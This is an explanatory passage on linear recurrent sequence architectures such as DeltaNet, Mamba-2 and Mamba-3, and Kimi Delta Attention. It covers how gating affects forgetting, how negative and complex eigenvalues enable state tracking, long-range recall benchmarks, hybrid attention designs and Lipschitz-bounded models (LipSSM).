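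Although L = 1, DeltaNet can forget quickly. Each write with β = 1 removes the part of every earlier trace that lies along the new key. If the keys point in random directions in n dimensions, a write removes 1/n of a trace's squared length on average. With n = 128, a trace loses half of its squared length after about 88 writes, and after 1,000 writes it has about 2% of its original length. For general β, the average fraction of squared length lost per write is β(2 − β)/n, which is zero at β = 2.

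### Why gates make a uniform L uninformative

Suppose a layer has a gate of 0.9999 at 990 of 1,000 steps and 0.5 at the other ten. The part of an early trace that remains is

0.9999^990 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.0009.

The largest gate value is 0.9999, so the fraction of an early input retained after 1,000 steps is at most 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90. The actual fraction is about a thousand times smaller, and the ten low gate values cause nearly 99% of the loss on a logarithmic scale. A constant gate of 0.993 would retain the same fraction, but the decay rate would then not depend on the input.

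The position of the low gates also matters. The state retains nearly all of an input that arrives after the last low gate and almost none of one that arrives before the first, but the uniform constant L is the same for both. To find how much of an input survives, we have to multiply the gates the model produced after reading it.

In Mamba-2, the layer computes a step size Δ_t from the input and uses it both to set the forget gate, exp(Δ_t A), and to scale the new input. With A = −1, a step size of 0.0001 gives a gate of 0.9999 and almost no write, while a step size of 0.69 gives a gate of about 0.5 and a write about 7,000 times stronger. Writing a token more strongly therefore also means forgetting more of what came before. Mamba-3 computes A from the input as well, so forgetting and writing can vary separately, but Lahoti and colleagues found that a fixed A performed about as well.

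Gated DeltaNet uses the delta rule to replace what the state holds under one key, and a separate gate to fade the whole state. Kimi Delta Attention, introduced in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), gives each key dimension its own gate. The layer can then preserve some dimensions while it forgets others faster, and it reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all the gates are equal (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). A single β still controls the strength of each write.

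### Tracking a state that changes

A model may need to track a value that inputs change, such as a variable in a program. The simplest test is again whether the model can tell if the number of 1s so far is odd. A layer can do this by flipping the sign of its state at every 1.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network of finite precision and depth can tell whether the number of 1s in an input is odd, at every input length, only if some layer's matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. For example, if the state is a single number and each 1 multiplies it by the same nonnegative number, then over a long run of 1s the state either moves steadily towards a limit or grows without bound. With finite precision it eventually stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating. Counting the 1s and having the output function check whether the count is odd also fails on long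 inputs, because the count eventually exceeds the precision of the state.

Negative eigenvalues are not enough for counting modulo 3. Under a constant input, a layer with only real eigenvalues ends up alternating between at most two states in finite precision, and the task needs three. A 120-degree rotation works because three turns return the state to its starting position. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo m requires a product of a layer's matrices to have a complex eigenvalue, unless m is a power of two. Powers of two are an exception because layers can act as the digits of a binary counter, each switching half as often as the one below.

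Mamba's gates and DeltaNet's original β, which lies between 0 and 1, do not allow negative eigenvalues in the transition matrices. Grazzi and colleagues replaced each Mamba gate α with 2α − 1 and doubled DeltaNet's β. The norms of the transition matrices stay at or below 1, so the change adds no risk of exploding states. DeltaNet can then swap two stored items in one step, because with β = 2 and the key (1, −1)/√2, its transition matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

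"Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues" (2024) reports tests of Mamba and DeltaNet models trained on sequences of up to 40 steps and tested on 40 to 256. Allowing negative eigenvalues raised both models from guessing to perfect scores on the odd-or-even task. On modular arithmetic without brackets, DeltaNet rose from 0.31 to 0.97 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but Mamba rose only from 0.10 to 0.24. Mamba's diagonal matrix with real entries cannot rotate the state, whereas several DeltaNet reflections in a row can.

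### Rotating in a single step

Each Mamba-3 update includes a rotation whose angles depend on the input. Lahoti and colleagues compared Mamba-3 with other models on similar tasks. Scores are again relative to guessing, with 100 as perfect. The Gated DeltaNet in this comparison allows negative eigenvalues.

| Model | Odd or even | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
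| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

Without the rotation, Mamba-3 performed close to chance on all three tasks. Mamba-3 also multiplies its state by a gate below 1, so the difference between odd and even fades if the gates stay below some fixed number less than 1. With gates of 0.9999, about 97% of the difference remains after 256 steps.

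Siems and colleagues obtain rotations from Kimi Delta Attention by letting its gates range from −1 to 1 and β from 0 to 2. A gate vector of (−1, 1) flips the sign of the first number in a two-number state, which is a reflection. A delta-rule step with β = 2 and the key (1, 1)/√2 is another reflection. Together they give the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which rotates the state by 90 degrees. Gated DeltaNet cannot do this in one step because its matrix is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues.

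They trained one-layer versions on sequences of up to 32 rearrangements of three or four objects. Only the version with both extensions worked well on much longer sequences, although its accuracy with four objects still declined. With three objects and only one extension, the score at long lengths was about 0.2, which a model can reach by tracking only whether the number of swaps is odd. The layer can in theory solve a harder task, based on the 60 rotations of an icosahedron, but standard training did not find the solution.

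The same extensions made little difference to language modelling. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the extended model averaged 54.06% on a set of multiple-choice and word-prediction tests, compared with 54.09% for the ordinary model. The trained model used complex eigenvalues, mainly in its first two layers, but these tests may rarely require state tracking.

All of these designs are still linear in the state, so the limit that Chung and colleagues proved for error correction applies to them too.

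### What the models recall at long range

Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested their recall. SWDE and FDA require a model to extract information from semi-structured or unstructured documents. In the needle test, a model has to find one fact in a long text. The table gives results for the second of three versions. The hybrids have one attention layer for every five recurrent ones.

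| Model | SWDE | FDA | Needle, 1,024 tokens | Needle, 2,048 | Needle, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 32.7 | 28.3 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 49.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 100.0 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 50.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 54.6 | 58.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 58.2 | 71.0 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
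| Mamba-3 hybrid | 58.5 | 65.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.4 |
| Mamba-3 hybrid, extra normalisation | 58.6 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |

All three recurrent models found the needle every time in 1,024 tokens, but scored about half as high as the Transformer on FDA. A model can write one conspicuous fact strongly into its state and then retain it by keeping its gates high. A document full of similar details is harder because the model has to fit them all into the same state before it is clear which one will be needed.

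Mamba-2's score dropped to 53.8 within the length it was trained on, so unfamiliar length cannot be the only problem. Fading and interference could both cause such a drop, and they cannot be distinguished from the scores alone. Multiplying the gate values between the needle and the question could distinguish them. If the product is near 1, interference is the more likely cause.

The Transformer's score of zero at 4,096 tokens has a different explanation, since its attention layers still store every token. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the cause may be its position encoding, because the model was not trained on positions beyond 2,048.

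Forgetting too little may also hurt performance on inputs longer than those used in training. With independent inputs and a constant gate of 0.9999, the state's norm is about 29% larger after 4,096 tokens than after 2,048, so later layers receive larger values than they did in training. The last row of the table fits this explanation. The extra normalisation, which rescales the recurrent layer's output to a standard size, raised the Mamba-3 hybrid's score at 4,096 tokens from 9.4 to 96.0 but lowered its FDA score from 65.9 to 52.4.

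A model trained for long-term use may show no decline with distance. *DPPM* tested a delta-rule memory that stores a user's preferences for a separate language model. With Qwen3-4B and the delta-rule memory alone, accuracy was 84.5% after 10 intervening turns of conversation, 87.0% after 70 and 86.4% after 300. Adding a second path, which averages over the whole history directly, raised accuracy at 300 turns to 87.7%. The memory reads the history in segments, so 300 turns may involve far fewer than 300 updates. The tests also cover only preferences, which are a small part of what was said.

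### Adding attention

In a hybrid, an early input can affect the output through the entries that the attention layers store, even if the recurrent updates do not retain it. So neither the Lipschitz constant of the recurrent layers nor Zhou's bound for fixed-size states limits the memory of the whole model.

Attention layers greatly improve recall even when most layers are recurrent. Siems and colleagues trained versions of Kimi Delta Attention with 1.3 billion parameters. The version with only recurrent layers scored 30.4% on FDA and 49.6% on SWDE, which both test recall. The version with one attention layer for every three recurrent ones scored 64.8% on both. The average on the other language tests barely changed, from 54.1% to 53.9%, so those tests are a poor measure of recall.

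In 2025 it was not clear that large models would keep recurrent layers. Raschka reports in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that one team returned to ordinary attention after finding that linear attention did poorly on reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Then Zhang and colleagues released Kimi Linear, a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters. On all their evaluations, it outperformed a model trained with the same recipe that used ordinary attention in every layer. It also cut the memory for past tokens by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast at a length of one million tokens.

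Kimi K3 is a much larger version of this design. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use attention over the whole text. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps the 69 recurrent layers, but its attention layers select at most 2,048 past tokens for each query. Tokens they skip at one step remain available at the next.

### A guaranteed bound on the whole network

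Some designers want a Lipschitz bound for a different reason, to guarantee that a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) builds this guarantee into a stack of linear recurrent layers with nonlinear outputs. For any two input sequences u and u′, the whole output sequences differ by at most ρ‖u − u′‖, where the designer chooses ρ.

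This constant ρ differs from L, the Lipschitz constant of the state update. For the scalar update s_t = a s_(t−1) + x_t, with a between 0 and 1 and the state as output, L is a, but the smallest ρ that works at every length is 1/(1 − a), or 10 when a = 0.9. Multiplying the inputs by 0.1 lowers this ρ to 1 without changing how fast the state forgets earlier inputs.

Multiplying the bounds of the layers gives a bound for the whole stack, but it is often far too high. For example, applying diag(2, 0.5) and then diag(0.5, 2) leaves every vector unchanged, although each matrix has a norm of 2 and the product of the norms is 4. LipSSM therefore passes information about the scale of each direction from one layer to the next.

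Within a layer, four matrices determine how the old state s and the input u produce the new state and the output. In suitably rescaled units, LipSSM arranges them as the blocks A, B, C and D of one matrix whose norm is at most 1. Before the nonlinearity, this gives

‖As + Bu‖² + ‖Cs + Du‖² ≤ ‖s‖² + ‖u‖².

The first term is the squared length of the new state, and the second is the squared length of the output. With u = 0, the inequality shows that A is nonexpansive in these units, though it may be expansive in the original ones. If A preserves the length of some s exactly, then Cs must be zero, so that part of the state cannot affect the output. This is because a trace that never faded and always affected the output would add the same amount to the output difference at every step, and the total would eventually exceed any fixed bound.

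Yoshino and colleagues checked the guarantee on networks of up to eight layers and sequences of 32 steps. With ρ set to 1, they searched for the most sensitive case and found values between 0.996 and 1.000, so the bound was correct and tight.

Yoshino and colleagues then trained a two-layer network to imitate the scalar update above, followed by tanh, over 100 steps. For a = 0.9, LipSSM had a normalised squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.43 for the best version of LipKernel, an earlier design that reads only a finite window of inputs. LipKernel's error was still at least 0.13 for a = 0.1, where inputs fade almost immediately, so memory does not explain the whole gap. LipSSM took about ten times as long to train. Its matrices stay the same for every input, unlike those of Mamba or Kimi Delta Attention. Yoshino and colleagues leave larger sequence tasks and more expressive updates to future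 work.
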